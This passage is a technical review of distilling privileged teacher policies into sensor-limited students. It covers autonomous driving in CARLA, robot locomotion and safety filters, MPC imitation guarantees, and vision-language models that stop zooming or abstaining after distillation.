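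**Intent asymmetry** is a difference between the route information given to the teacher and the student. The teacher, PDM-Lite, plans along a detailed path, whereas the student, TFv5, receives a single target point that may be up to 200 m away. If that point lies in the next lane, TFv5 may not have enough information to determine when to change lanes. Nguyen and colleagues observed it steering aggressively towards such targets and ignoring surrounding traffic, even in clear weather on open roads.

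### How the researchers changed the teacher

Nguyen and colleagues modified PDM-Lite to reduce the first two asymmetries. *Supplementary Material for LEAD* explains that all these modifications affect the teacher's choice of speed, while its planned route and manoeuvres around obstacles remain the same.

The teacher's input now leaves out road users that the student's sensors could not detect, to narrow the gap between what the two can see. The simulator identifies which object each camera pixel belongs to, so the software counts how many pixels of each vehicle or pedestrian are visible. The teacher also ignores traffic lights outside the camera's view. Some overhead lights are hard to see from close to the stop line, so the teacher now stops further back, where the student can still see the signal.

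Speed limits needed a different solution because the student isn't given the limit and only sometimes sees a sign. The new teacher uses the posted limit or the second-highest speed among nearby vehicles, whichever is lower. The student can estimate the speed of traffic from its own observations.

The researchers also programmed the teacher to slow down where the view is poor: at obstructed junctions, beside dense rows of parked cars, and in rain, fog or darkness. For each camera, they calculate a visibility score from the points in the scene:

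s = (q / d_max) · (|P_vis| / |P|)

q is a high quantile of the distances to the relevant visible points, so it measures roughly how far the camera can see. d_max scales this distance. P is the set of all valid points, and P_vis is the subset that passes filters for height, distance and type of object. The score lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the view becomes more obstructed.

Together, these reductions lower the target speed by at most 1.75 m/s, or about 6 km/h. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, the teacher still drives at 23.7 km/h. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 13.3 m to 9.7 m.

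Several changes address the uncertainty asymmetry:

- **Pedestrians:** The old teacher forecast whether its path would cross a pedestrian's and often stopped late or not at all. The new one stops as soon as enough pixels of a moving pedestrian are visible.
- **Emergency vehicles:** The old teacher often slowed slightly to let them pass, relying on their exact motion. The new one stops completely once there is strong evidence of an emergency vehicle, and waits until the danger is over.
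- **Turns across traffic:** When checking for collisions, the new teacher treats potentially conflicting vehicles as twice their real length, width and height.

Doubling the length of a 4.5 m car adds 2.25 m at each end, which the car covers in about 0.16 seconds at 50 km/h. If the car is four seconds away, that would allow for an error of only about 4% in its predicted arrival time. The larger boxes therefore give a student little protection if it badly misjudges a car's speed, although the new teacher also brakes for visible hazards nearby without relying on a precise forecast.

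Hiding road users from the teacher and making it more cautious have different effects. If Warrington and colleagues' teacher had no information about the child, it would pass the truck at the speed limit in every trial. A student could copy that behaviour perfectly, leaving no imitation gap, but it would still hit children. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning with a limited view might learn to slow down. PDM-Lite follows fixed rules, so Nguyen and colleagues had to add the precaution themselves.

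### What the driving score measures

CARLA's driving score for a route is

driving score = R · Π p_j^(n_j)

where R is the percentage of the route completed, n_j is the number of infractions of type j, and p_j is the penalty factor for that type. The overall score is the average across routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

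A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50. A car that drives faultlessly but stops halfway also scores 50, and a car that completes the route but runs two red lights scores 49. The benchmark gives these outcomes nearly equal scores even though their consequences are very different.

The formula can also reward stopping early. A car that completes 60% of its route without infractions scores 60. If it goes on to finish the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light on the way, its score falls to 42. CARLA's organisers later replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one to remove this incentive. Nguyen and colleagues used the older formula but did not make their students stop early.

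### Results with the same student and a different teacher

Nguyen and colleagues tested the changes to the teacher by training TFv5 on data from each version. They used the same network, routes and amount of data (about 40 hours of driving) each time, and averaged the results over three training runs.

On Longest6 v2, a closed-loop test with 36 routes of about 2 km, the driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 m, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The second increase is small but larger than the variation between training runs. Longer routes give a student more opportunities to commit infractions, and each infraction multiplies the score by a penalty factor below one.

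Nguyen and colleagues' earlier draft breaks down the Longest6 v2 result by type of infraction. The rates below are per kilometre driven.

| Infraction | Effect on the score | Student of the old teacher | Student of the new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | × 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Hitting a vehicle | × 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.65 |
| Hitting a fixed object | × 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Running a red light | × 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
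| Running a stop sign | × 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Leaving the lane | Loses credit for distance off the road | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Deviating from the route | Ends the run | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Becoming blocked | Ends the run | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Vehicle collisions fell by about half and red-light violations by more than 90%. The drop in pedestrian collisions is less certain because so few occurred. If each of the three students drove all 36 routes once, the rates correspond to roughly eight pedestrian collisions under the old teacher and three under the new one. These counts also cover every kind of pedestrian encounter, not just people emerging from behind parked vehicles.

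The driving score rose because the student committed fewer infractions, even though its average route completion fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Route completion varied so much between training runs that this fall may be due to chance. The improved student still hit another vehicle about once every 1.5 km.

#### How much of the gain came from better alignment

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to aligning the teacher with the student's sensors, because the teacher itself did not score higher. The old and new teachers both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, but the old one completed every route, while the new one completed 93% of the distance on average. The new teacher must therefore have lost less to infractions. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes the teacher completed without an infraction rose from 92.3% to 96.6%.

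The new teacher was therefore safer as well as easier to copy, and either change could have made its student safer. The supplement lists other changes that have little to do with what the student can see. The top speed at urban junctions fell from 17.77 to 7 m/s (about 64 to 25 km/h), the speed for overtaking fell from 50 to 40 km/h, and the minimum distance to bicycles rose from 1 to 6 m. A student that copied these habits could crash less often even if it had all the information the old teacher had.

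The experiment changed the teacher in several ways at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Testing two more teachers would help separate the effects. One would keep its full information but drive at the lower speeds and with the larger margins, and the other would lose sight of hidden road users without becoming more cautious. If the first teacher produced most of the improvement, the old teacher's lack of caution would explain the problem better than its privileged information.

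The red-light result is the easiest to connect to visibility. A student can't learn to wait for a signal its camera can no longer see, and the new teacher stops where the light remains in view. But the new teacher also differs in other ways, including a longer time margin when approaching red lights.

### The gap that remains

Nguyen and colleagues addressed the intent asymmetry by giving the student the previous, current and next target points. They also moved this information to an earlier stage of the network so that the student could interpret it alongside the surrounding traffic. These changes raised the Longest6 v2 score from 34.1 to 42.1. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 0.33 to 0.01 per kilometre, and collisions with vehicles fell from 0.65 to 0.42.

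However, route deviations rose from 0.10 to 0.33 per kilometre. When the old student drifted off course, it had recovered by steering straight towards the target point, which had also made it drive into traffic.

The final student, TFv6, also had 73 hours of training data, radar and a retuned controller. It scored about 62 on Longest6 v2, 40 points more than the original student. The changes to the teacher account for about 12 of those points and the changes to the target points for another eight. The remaining 20 or so came mostly from the larger dataset, the controller and the choice of network, so privileged information was only part of the original problem.

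On Bench2Drive, TFv6 had a driving score of 95.2, compared with 96.8 for its teacher. Their success rates, which count only routes completed without an infraction, differed more, at 86.8% for the student and 96.6% for the teacher. The student therefore failed almost four times as often, on 13.2% of routes compared with 3.4%.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to the limits of behaviour cloning, such as compounding errors. That is plausible, since they trained TFv6 only on recordings of the teacher, but they did not measure how much of the gap these limits cause. They suggest trying DAgger or reinforcement learning next. If a gap remained after DAgger, showing the student the hidden road users would test whether missing information was responsible.

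Tests in Town13, a large simulated town, show that unfamiliar surroundings also cause failures. On a driving score adjusted for distance, TFv6 scored 4.0 when its training data excluded the town and 14.7 when the data included it, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. TFv6's sensors provided the same kinds of information in both cases, so hidden road users don't explain the difference between TFv6's two scores.

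Better sensors can also reduce the asymmetry by giving the student more of the teacher's information. A smaller network with cameras facing in every direction scored 43 on Longest6 v2 with cameras alone, 52 with lidar added and 54 with both lidar and radar. But CARLA's radar is unrealistically good. It measures the speed of approaching objects exactly, works as well in rain and fog as in clear weather, and produces none of the false detections that reflections cause in real radar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the radar benefit they measured as an upper limit.

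### Evidence from real roads and deployed cars

The closed-loop evidence in *LEAD* comes entirely from simulation. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of their student on recordings of real driving. Training on simulated data improved its results on three benchmarks, including Waymo's, where its average rating rose from 7.51 to 7.76 out of 10. But this training used only the simulator's labels for objects and roads, not the teacher's driving. The results therefore suggest that simulated data helped the student interpret real scenes, but they don't show whether a simulated teacher's caution carries over to real roads.

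Learning from human drivers could avoid part of the problem. People can't see through a parked truck either, so recordings of careful drivers show them slowing down beside one. But the teacher would again know more than the student if the camera had a narrower view than the driver, or if a developer labelled the recording using knowledge of what happened later. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to human demonstrations.

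Commercial driverless cars already use distillation. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that the company trains large teacher models to drive, then distils them into smaller students that run in real time on the car's computer. It attributes the students' quality to the capacity of the teachers and the efficiency of distillation. If teacher and student receive the same sensor data, their difference in size creates no imitation gap.

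Waymo (2026) adds that a separate AI-based system in the car monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued in an interview with Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end models introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

A monitor with the same sensors as the student can't detect a hidden child either. It could still enforce a speed limit based on how far the car can see, a rule the student may never have learned from its teacher. Waymo had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Axios. A safety record from those miles would describe the complete system, including any monitor, so it couldn't establish how safely a distilled student drives by itself.

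A record of the car braking late for a pedestrian who had been out of sight would not be enough to trace a real crash to privileged distillation, because slow perception can produce the same record and some such crashes are unavoidable at any reasonable speed. Investigators would also need to know what information the teacher had during training and how it drove past similar obstructions. They could then train a second student from a teacher limited to the car's own sensors and simulate the crash to see whether that student approached more slowly than the first.

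## Which physical limits robot students keep

One hypothesis is that robot students keep limits on the robot's own body, such as maximum torque or tilt, because they can sense what those limits depend on. They would keep limits that involve the surroundings, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, only as far as their sensors reveal those surroundings. Joint sensors measure how far each leg has bent and how fast it is moving, while a camera covers only part of the surroundings. Similarly, a student model that drives a car can always read its own speed but may be unable to see a child behind a truck.

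Studies of walking, wheeled and flying robots mostly fit this hypothesis, but few separated hazards the student could not detect from hazards it detected but handled badly.

### Limits on the robot's own body

Many walking robots don't choose torques directly. The policy picks a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts it into a torque:

τ = K_p · (q* − q) − K_d · q̇

Here q* is the target angle, q is the actual angle, q̇ is the speed of the joint, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. The student chooses q* and measures q and q̇, so it has enough information to compute the torque when it acts. With K_p = 4, a target half a radian from the current angle commands a torque of 2 newton-metres at a stationary joint. The robot's motion sensors also show how far its body is tilting.

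Staying upright and within torque limits can also depend on things the robot doesn't measure, such as ground friction or the weight of a load. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets a four-legged robot infer these from its recent movements. In simulation, one network compresses the true friction, load and other parameters into a short list of numbers, and the walking policy learns to use that list. A second network then learns to estimate the list from recent joint readings and actions, and the deployed robot uses this estimate.

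The robot can infer the hidden parameters because they affect how it moves. If a 12 kg robot picks up a 3 kg load, the same force accelerates it 20% less. Friction is harder to infer because the robot can tell how much grip a foot had only if the foot slipped. Otherwise, it learns only that the grip was enough. A robot without vision also can't sense the ground ahead, such as a patch of ice, until a foot touches it.

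#### Torque and tilt in robot parkour

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) measured how well students kept physical limits. The robot, Solo-12, is a light quadruped with weak motors and 3D-printed plastic shells, so excessive torques and hard falls can damage it. The teacher received a height map of the nearby terrain and the height of anything overhead. The student had to climb steps, leap over gaps and crawl under obstacles using body sensors and a depth camera.

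The researchers expressed each constraint as an amount of violation, such as |τ| − τ_limit for torque. During training, a positive value creates a chance that the attempt counts as over, and larger violations raise that chance. An attempt that counts as over earns no future reward. The researchers trained their own student with reinforcement learning under these constraints, taking half its training examples from recordings of the teacher and half from its own attempts. For comparison, they also trained students purely by imitation, with behaviour cloning and with DAgger.

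On most levels, the main student's torque violations stayed below 4% and its tilt violations below 10%. The teacher and the imitation students had similar results. On terrain with gaps, however, the imitation students often jumped short, or ignored the gap and fell in. As the hypothesis predicts, they kept limits on their own bodies but often failed to respond properly to the terrain.

Chane-Sane and colleagues counted violations only in runs where the robot completed the level, so their comparison leaves out the falls. They also did not test hidden gaps separately from visible ones. Leaping requires precise timing, so a student could fail to clear a gap that its camera showed clearly. They attribute their own student's advantage to closer coordination between vision and movement.

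Another of their experiments shows that sensing a limit is not enough to keep a student within it. They trained a student on recordings from the same constrained teacher but removed the constraints from the student's own reinforcement learning. This student travelled further and violated the limits much more often. It had the same joint sensors as before, so missing information can't explain the change. Its reward favoured progress, and nothing in its training now discouraged violations.

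The real Solo-12 succeeded in 85% of its attempts at climbing, leaping and crawling. It appeared to stay within its motor limits but probably drew more current than its batteries could safely supply, which may have damaged them. The researchers had not anticipated this, so they did not include a battery limit in the simulation or the constraints. The teacher therefore never learned to stay within one, so this was not a behaviour lost in distillation.

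#### Recovering from a push

A robot can also use its own movement to infer an outside push that it can't measure directly. *SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gave its teachers the exact external force and torque on a four-legged robot. The students had only body sensors and a history of 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds at the real robot's control rate. One student yields to pushes by an adjustable amount, another restores balance after dangerous ones, and a learned monitor chooses between them.

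The table gives the share of simulated pushes that the robot survived without falling over or letting its body touch the ground.

| Force of the push | Teacher | Student | Same training without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–300 N | 99.78% | 99.71% | 70.21% |
| 300–600 N | 93.81% | 90.77% | 21.19% |

The student and teacher did almost equally well under the weaker pushes. Under the stronger ones, the student failed 9.2% of the time and the teacher 6.2%. Some of this difference may come from delay, because the student has to detect the robot's movement before it can infer the push, while the teacher receives the force immediately. A 600 N push would add 0.8 m/s to the speed of an unrestrained 15 kg robot within a single 20-millisecond control step. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much this delay mattered.

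This was an easier test than the one with the child behind the truck, because the robot's teacher had no warning before a push began, while the driving teacher had the child's position in advance. The success rate supports the claim that students can infer hidden forces, but it counts falls rather than torque violations, so it gives no direct evidence about joint limits.

### Limits that depend on the surroundings

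Engineers often enforce a safe distance from obstacles with a control barrier function, a rule that corrects any action about to take the robot out of its safe set. They define a function h of the state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. In its simplest form, the rule accepts an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A filter built on this rule leaves acceptable actions unchanged and replaces any other with the closest acceptable one.

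If a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, then h = d − 0.5, where d is its distance from the wall. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h at rate v, so the rule limits v to α(d − 0.5). With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m away but only 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. The filter needs d for this calculation, so it can't respond to an obstacle that the robot hasn't detected.

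#### A safety filter that uses only a camera

In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a student to do the filter's job from camera images. Their wheeled robot has one forward-facing camera and moves among fixed obstacles and a walking person. A separate navigation policy proposes an acceleration and a turning rate. The student takes this proposal, the robot's speed and three recent images, and outputs a corrected action.

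The teacher works in a photorealistic simulation that contains everyone's exact position, but the researchers limited the teacher to what the student could infer. The teacher responds to a person only if they were in the camera's view in at least one of the three images, and it estimates their current position from the last sighting. Because people can change speed or direction after leaving the view, the teacher subtracts a margin from h that grows with the effect of this uncertainty.

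Most proposals need no correction, so a student could reach a low loss by passing them all through unchanged. To counter this, Yoo and colleagues had the teacher correct many extra proposals for each recorded situation, plus more near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions. They also trained the student's vision network to predict whether the person was in view.

The table averages their simulation results over three navigation policies in three places, with 100 trials of each combination.

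| Measure | No filter | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 48.9% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Avoided all collisions | 53.0% | 91.5% | 86.1% |
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 25.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Hit the person | 21.6% | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| Average closest distance, counting failed trials as zero | 0.20 m | 0.34 m | 0.32 m |

The student achieved about 86% of the teacher's reduction in collisions but still collided about 1.6 times as often as the teacher. The gap between them looks much smaller in average distance, so that measure would be a poor substitute for collision counts.

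The student learned the teacher's margin for uncertainty. When Yoo and colleagues removed this margin, the teacher hit the person in 12.1% of trials, up from 7.3%, and a student trained on that teacher did so in 15.3%, up from 10.8%. The student could learn the precaution because the teacher took it in situations the student could recognise. A real robot avoided collisions in 71 of 90 runs with the filter and 39 of 90 without it.

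These tests don't separate collisions with people who came from outside the camera's view from collisions with people the robot had already seen. Limiting the teacher narrows the imitation gap, but it can't prevent the first kind of collision, because neither teacher nor student reacts until the person is in view. The researchers didn't train a student from an unrestricted teacher, so the results don't show how much the restriction helped.

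#### Recording recoveries from danger

A student may also hit an obstacle that its sensors detect, because a careful teacher rarely gets close enough to demonstrate an escape. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, address this with MPC-SafeGIL, a method that disturbs each of the teacher's actions during recording to push the robot towards danger. The training data contains the action the teacher chose, without the disturbance, so it shows the student how to recover.

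In tests of the method on a small quadrotor, the teacher had complete information about the obstacles, while the student had readings from eight distance sensors and its own velocity. In simulation, the student flew safely from 73 of 100 starting positions, compared with 41 for a student trained by plain behaviour cloning. On the real quadrotor, the figures were 9 of 12 and 3 of 12.

Both students had the same sensors, so the improvement must have come from better training data. In one recurring failure, the cloned student correctly backed away from an obstacle but then kept flying backwards after the way ahead had cleared. Its training recordings contained few examples of backward flight. Qiu and colleagues did not test hidden obstacles separately, so missing information may still have caused some of the remaining crashes.

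Their tests with a simulated racing car also show that DAgger, which has the teacher label the situations a student reaches, helps only if the teacher acts well in those situations. DAgger did worse than plain cloning in these tests because the scripted teacher steered towards the nearest point on a planned route, which works when the car is close to the route but produces erratic, aggressive steering elsewhere.

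#### Adding the constraint to the loss

An ordinary imitation loss doesn't depend on how dangerous an error is. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT*, therefore added penalties for breaking constraints to the loss of a student that plans paths for drones:

loss = imitation error + Σ_i λ_i · violation_i

The imitation error compares the points defining the student's planned path with the teacher's. The other terms penalise speeds and accelerations outside the drone's limits, abrupt changes where parts of the path join, and paths that pass too close to obstacles. Each weight λ_i sets how heavily a violation counts in the loss. The clearance penalty uses the teacher's exact obstacle positions, so it applies even when the student can't see the obstacle.

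A simplified example shows what such a penalty can do about hidden hazards. Suppose an unseen obstacle lies ahead with probability p. The teacher moves 1 m sideways if the obstacle is there and flies straight otherwise. The student has to choose the same sideways distance y, between 0 and 1 m, in both cases. If the imitation error is half the squared difference, the average loss is

(1 − p) · y²/2 + p · [(1 − y)²/2 + λ(1 − y)]

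Setting its derivative to zero gives

y = p(1 + λ)

up to the maximum of 1 m. With imitation alone, λ is zero and the student moves aside by p metres, which is 10 cm if the obstacle is there one time in ten. A weight of 9 makes it move the full metre. If the obstacle is there only one time in a hundred, the weight has to be 99. The penalty can therefore teach the student to allow for something it can't see, but rarer hazards need larger weights.

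The student did better with a record of past images, which still show obstacles that have left the camera's view. Among densely packed cylinders, it reached the goal in 96 of 100 simulated trials, compared with 100 for the teacher and 82 for a version that received only the current image. Through gates 1.3 m wide, the student succeeded 83 times with past images and never without them, while the teacher again succeeded every time.

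In the dense arena, the student did best with a history of 10 images, succeeding in 96 trials, compared with 86 with 5 images and 89 with 15. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 15-image history made the policy harder to train.

The researchers did not test a version without the constraint penalties, so their results don't show how much the penalties contributed. They also didn't separate obstacles the student had never seen from those it had seen earlier, and the obstacles didn't move. They state that the penalties encourage the drone to respect its limits but don't guarantee that it will.

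#### Keeping the camera pointed at the danger

A robot's movements affect what its sensors can detect. In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) argue that most collisions in their quadrotor tests happen when the drone moves in a direction its camera isn't facing. They trained a policy to turn the drone towards its path, avoid flying sideways and slow down near obstacles. The policy has no teacher to copy, so training adjusts it directly from the simulator's measurements of how well each flight meets these aims.

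Across 18 simulated scenarios with stationary obstacles, collisions fell from 8.2% with the starting policy to 2.9%. With moving obstacles, they fell from 36.0% to 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not break down collisions by whether the obstacle had been in view.

Much of the overall improvement may have come from slowing down at the right moments rather than from the camera's direction. In a further test that added only the penalty for speed near obstacles and gave both policies the same range of speed commands, collisions fell from 8.4% to 2.6% in four scenarios.

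Privileged information affects this policy through the loss. During training, the simulator measures the exact distance to the nearest obstacle in every direction, but the camera covers only 89 degrees. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may therefore learn manoeuvres that its observations don't support. For example, if training scenes often had a wall on one side, the drone might learn to avoid that side without seeing anything there.

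Even a student that receives obstacle positions may collide, because it also has to act correctly and in time. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a student to adjust a robot arm's planned movements around obstacles. In use, the student still received the position and size of each nearby obstacle, and lacked only the teacher's information about the task, such as the target object's location. Its collision rates nevertheless ranged from 8% to 34% across six simulated settings.

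### What a guarantee needs

The success rates above come from particular tests and don't guarantee that a student will respect a limit elsewhere. Control engineers have developed such guarantees for students that imitate model predictive control (MPC). An MPC teacher plans a short sequence of actions that keeps the predicted states within their constraints, carries out the first action, then plans again. This takes a lot of computation, so developers train a faster neural network to copy it. Both receive the full state, so the student has the same information as the teacher but lacks its planning procedure.

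Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, start with a teacher that stays safe even if every action is wrong by up to a chosen amount η. To leave room for these errors, the teacher plans with tighter constraints than the real ones. For a state k steps ahead, it uses only a fraction 1 − ε_k of the permitted range, where

ε_k = ε · (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

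Here ε is proportional to η, and r, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the effect of an error dies away. With ε = 0.02 and r = 0.9, the reduction approaches 20% for states far ahead. Tolerating larger errors shrinks the permitted range further, and eventually no workable plan remains.

The student must then stay within the tolerated error:

‖π_S(x) − π_T(x)‖ ≤ η

for every relevant state x. If it does, the student behaves exactly like the teacher with a disturbance that the teacher can withstand, so the teacher's guarantee also covers the student.

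The last step is to check this condition in the states that the student reaches. Hertneck and colleagues run the student from n randomly chosen starting states and compare its action with the teacher's at every step. A run passes only if the error never exceeds η before the system reaches a region where a simple backup controller is known to be safe. If a fraction m of the runs pass, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

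probability of passing ≥ m − √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

If every run passes, this formula requires about 26,500 runs to give 99% confidence that at least 99% of future runs would pass too. An exact calculation for the case of no failures requires only 459, but showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails would still take about 4.6 million. The result is also conservative, because a run can fail the check without breaking any constraint.

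#### Later versions of the guarantee

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) extends the method to a robot arm and allows for differences between the real arm and the model used for planning. It subtracts the largest expected effect of these differences from the total disturbance the teacher can withstand. The student's errors must fit within what remains.

More recent methods aim to make the error small enough before deployment, without relying on a statistical test afterwards. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training process around a chosen error bound. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives a guarantee from how densely the training data covers the possible states and how quickly the two policies' actions can change as the state changes.

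The basic reasoning is simple. Suppose the teacher's action changes by at most L_T per unit of distance between states, and the student's by at most L_S. If every state lies within distance r of a training example, then

error anywhere ≤ largest error on the training examples + (L_T + L_S) · r

With a training error of 0.01, a combined rate of change of 10 and a tolerance of 0.05, r can be at most 0.004. A regular grid over four state variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, would then need 125 values of each variable, or about 244 million examples. Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. Solo-12's depth images have 2,304 pixels each, so covering every possible image this way is impossible.

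#### Why an unseen object breaks the guarantee

All these methods assume that the student can tell apart the states in which the teacher acts differently. Suppose a camera image looks the same whether or not a person is behind a wall. The teacher brakes at 7 m/s² if someone is there and accelerates at 1 m/s² if not. The student must take the same action in both cases, so in at least one of them its error is 4 m/s² or more:

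largest error ≥ |a_1 − a_2| / 2

where a_1 and a_2 are the teacher's two actions. More training data can't reduce this error. The guarantee would require a teacher that stays safe even when it brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 7, so the teacher would have to approach the wall more slowly in the first place.

The guarantee based on rates of change fails in this example. The teacher's action changes by 8 m/s² while the student's input stays the same, so no finite rate L_T can relate the two. A small training error in other situations doesn't bound the error here.

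A statistical test could reveal the problem, but only if people appear behind walls in the test runs. Hoeffding's inequality applies to future runs whose starting states come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the simulator never places anyone behind a wall, a student can pass every run and still hit someone there after deployment. The decodability bound also depends on how often hidden situations occur, but it limits the chance of acting on the wrong state rather than the size of the error.

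An unknown load is easier to allow for than a hidden person, because a developer can usually say how heavy the load might be. If a robot arm will carry at most 1 kg, the teacher can reserve part of its tolerance for the difference that the load causes between the model and the real arm. The student can then stay within its limits before it has worked out the exact weight. A person hidden behind a wall might require the robot to stop completely, and a small allowance for error can't cover the difference between stopping and driving on.

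## Students that stop looking, asking and doubting

A teacher that already has the answer never needs to look for it, so its demonstrations contain no searching, asking or checking for a student to copy. In Tiger Door, for example, the teacher never pressed the button that reveals where the tiger is. A student that averages its teacher's actions may choose one that is wrong for its situation, but in this case the action the student needs never appears in the demonstrations.

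The drug-dose model described earlier could fail in the same way. Its teacher has a note recording whether the user is a clinician, so the teacher has no reason to ask. A student without the note should often ask before answering, but its training data contains no examples of asking.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Look Before You LEAP* that reweighting training examples can't supply the missing action. Even if the teacher occasionally takes it, with probability at most ε, the student that minimizes the forward KL also takes it with probability at most ε.

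They illustrate the lost reward with a hidden fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A correct answer earns 1, and inspecting the fact first reduces the reward by c, which is less than 1/2. The teacher already has the fact, so it answers at once and earns 1. A student that inspects the fact before answering earns 1 − c, but one that never inspects it earns at most 1/2 on average. If c is 0.1, answering at once, as the teacher does, reduces the student's average reward from 0.9 to 0.5.

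The training loss may not reveal the problem. If a teacher answers immediately in every situation, the student can copy that habit perfectly, and the habit adds nothing to the mutual-information floor.

### Robots that don't search

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained robots to move their cameras in search of objects. Their method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression (AAWR), uses privileged information to judge the robot's actions instead of to choose a teacher's. Training maximises the average of

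exp( A(s, z, a) / β ) · log π_S(a | z)

over recorded actions, where z is what the robot has observed and s is the privileged information. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better action a is than the behaviour that produced the recordings. The constant β sets how strongly the advantage counts. With β at 1, an action with an advantage of 1 has a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 has a weight of 0.37.

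The recordings come from demonstrations and, in some tasks, the robot's own attempts. A camera movement that leads to the object can therefore receive a large weight, even though a teacher given the object's position would never make it. But the recordings must include some searching, because the method can only give weight to actions that were recorded.

In one simulated task, a small robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to find an object and pick it up. The privileged teacher went straight to the object, and the student distilled from it learned to approach the centre of the workspace. The student succeeded about 80% of the time but failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. A policy trained with AAWR learned to scan the workspace first and succeeded 100% of the time.

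The other tests had no privileged teacher. Behaviour cloning imitated successful demonstrations instead, so its results show the limits of those demonstrations, not the effect of hidden information. In four tasks, a real robot arm searched shelves and cabinets with its wrist camera, then π0, a general-purpose robot policy, took control of the arm to grasp the object. Each cell of the table gives a search score, for finding the object and keeping it in view, followed by the percentage of trials in which π0 grasped it.

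| Task | AAWR | Same method without privileged information | Behaviour cloning | Hand-written exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf-P | 92 / 44% | 80 / 0% | 30 / 20% | 64 / 44% |
| Bookshelf-D | 81 / 44% | 63 / 17% | 48 / 17% | 96 / 22% |
| Shelf and cabinet | 78 / 40% | 52 / 10% | 28 / 15% | 53 / 45% |
| Complex scene | 73 / 50% | 33 / 40% | 32 / 15% | 78 / 30% |

The hand-written search sometimes did as well as AAWR, but it took roughly three to seven times as many steps. In another real-world task, the robot had only its joint readings and the object's starting position. AAWR picked up the object in 89% of trials, compared with 41% for cloning.

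AAWR also beat the version without privileged information in a simulated task where the object was always visible, so better searching doesn't explain all of its advantage. Hu and colleagues suggest that exact object positions make it easier to learn which actions are good, even when the robot could work out those positions from its images.

### Vision-language models that answer without zooming

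A robot trained from scratch may never acquire a habit of searching, but a language model often has such habits already, and distillation can remove them. Dai and colleagues measured this loss in models that answer questions about images and can call a tool to enlarge part of an image.

In this form of self-distillation, the teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, while the student receives the whole image. In the training examples, the relevant region takes up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual tokens and 68% of the teacher's. The crop alone raised the original model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%. Developers hope the student will learn to see small details without zooming.

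The table compares Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with four students that other researchers trained from it and with LEAP, the remedy Dai and colleagues propose. The last column shows results on 200 questions for which they masked the evidence in the image, so the right response was to abstain.

| Model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Questions on which it zoomed | False claims accepted | Abstained when the evidence was masked |
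|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5% | 100% | 35.1% | 74.0% |
| Vision-OPD | 76.8% | 49.7% | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| VAD | 79.1% | 58.7% | 61.0% | 29.0% |
| OPD-Aha | 80.5% | 22.8% | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| OPD-V | 77.4% | 7.1% | 62.8% | 30.5% |
| LEAP | 82.2% | 87.3% | 45.3% | 38.5% |

All four earlier students became more accurate on the benchmarks but zoomed less, accepted more false claims and abstained less often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss these losses.

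The students had become more likely to answer "yes" to both true and false claims, so they were no better at telling the two apart. In another test, the researchers asked whether particular objects appeared in an image but supplied no image. The original model answered "yes" 2.8% of the time, while the rates for the earlier 4- and 9-billion-parameter students ranged from 32% to 93%.

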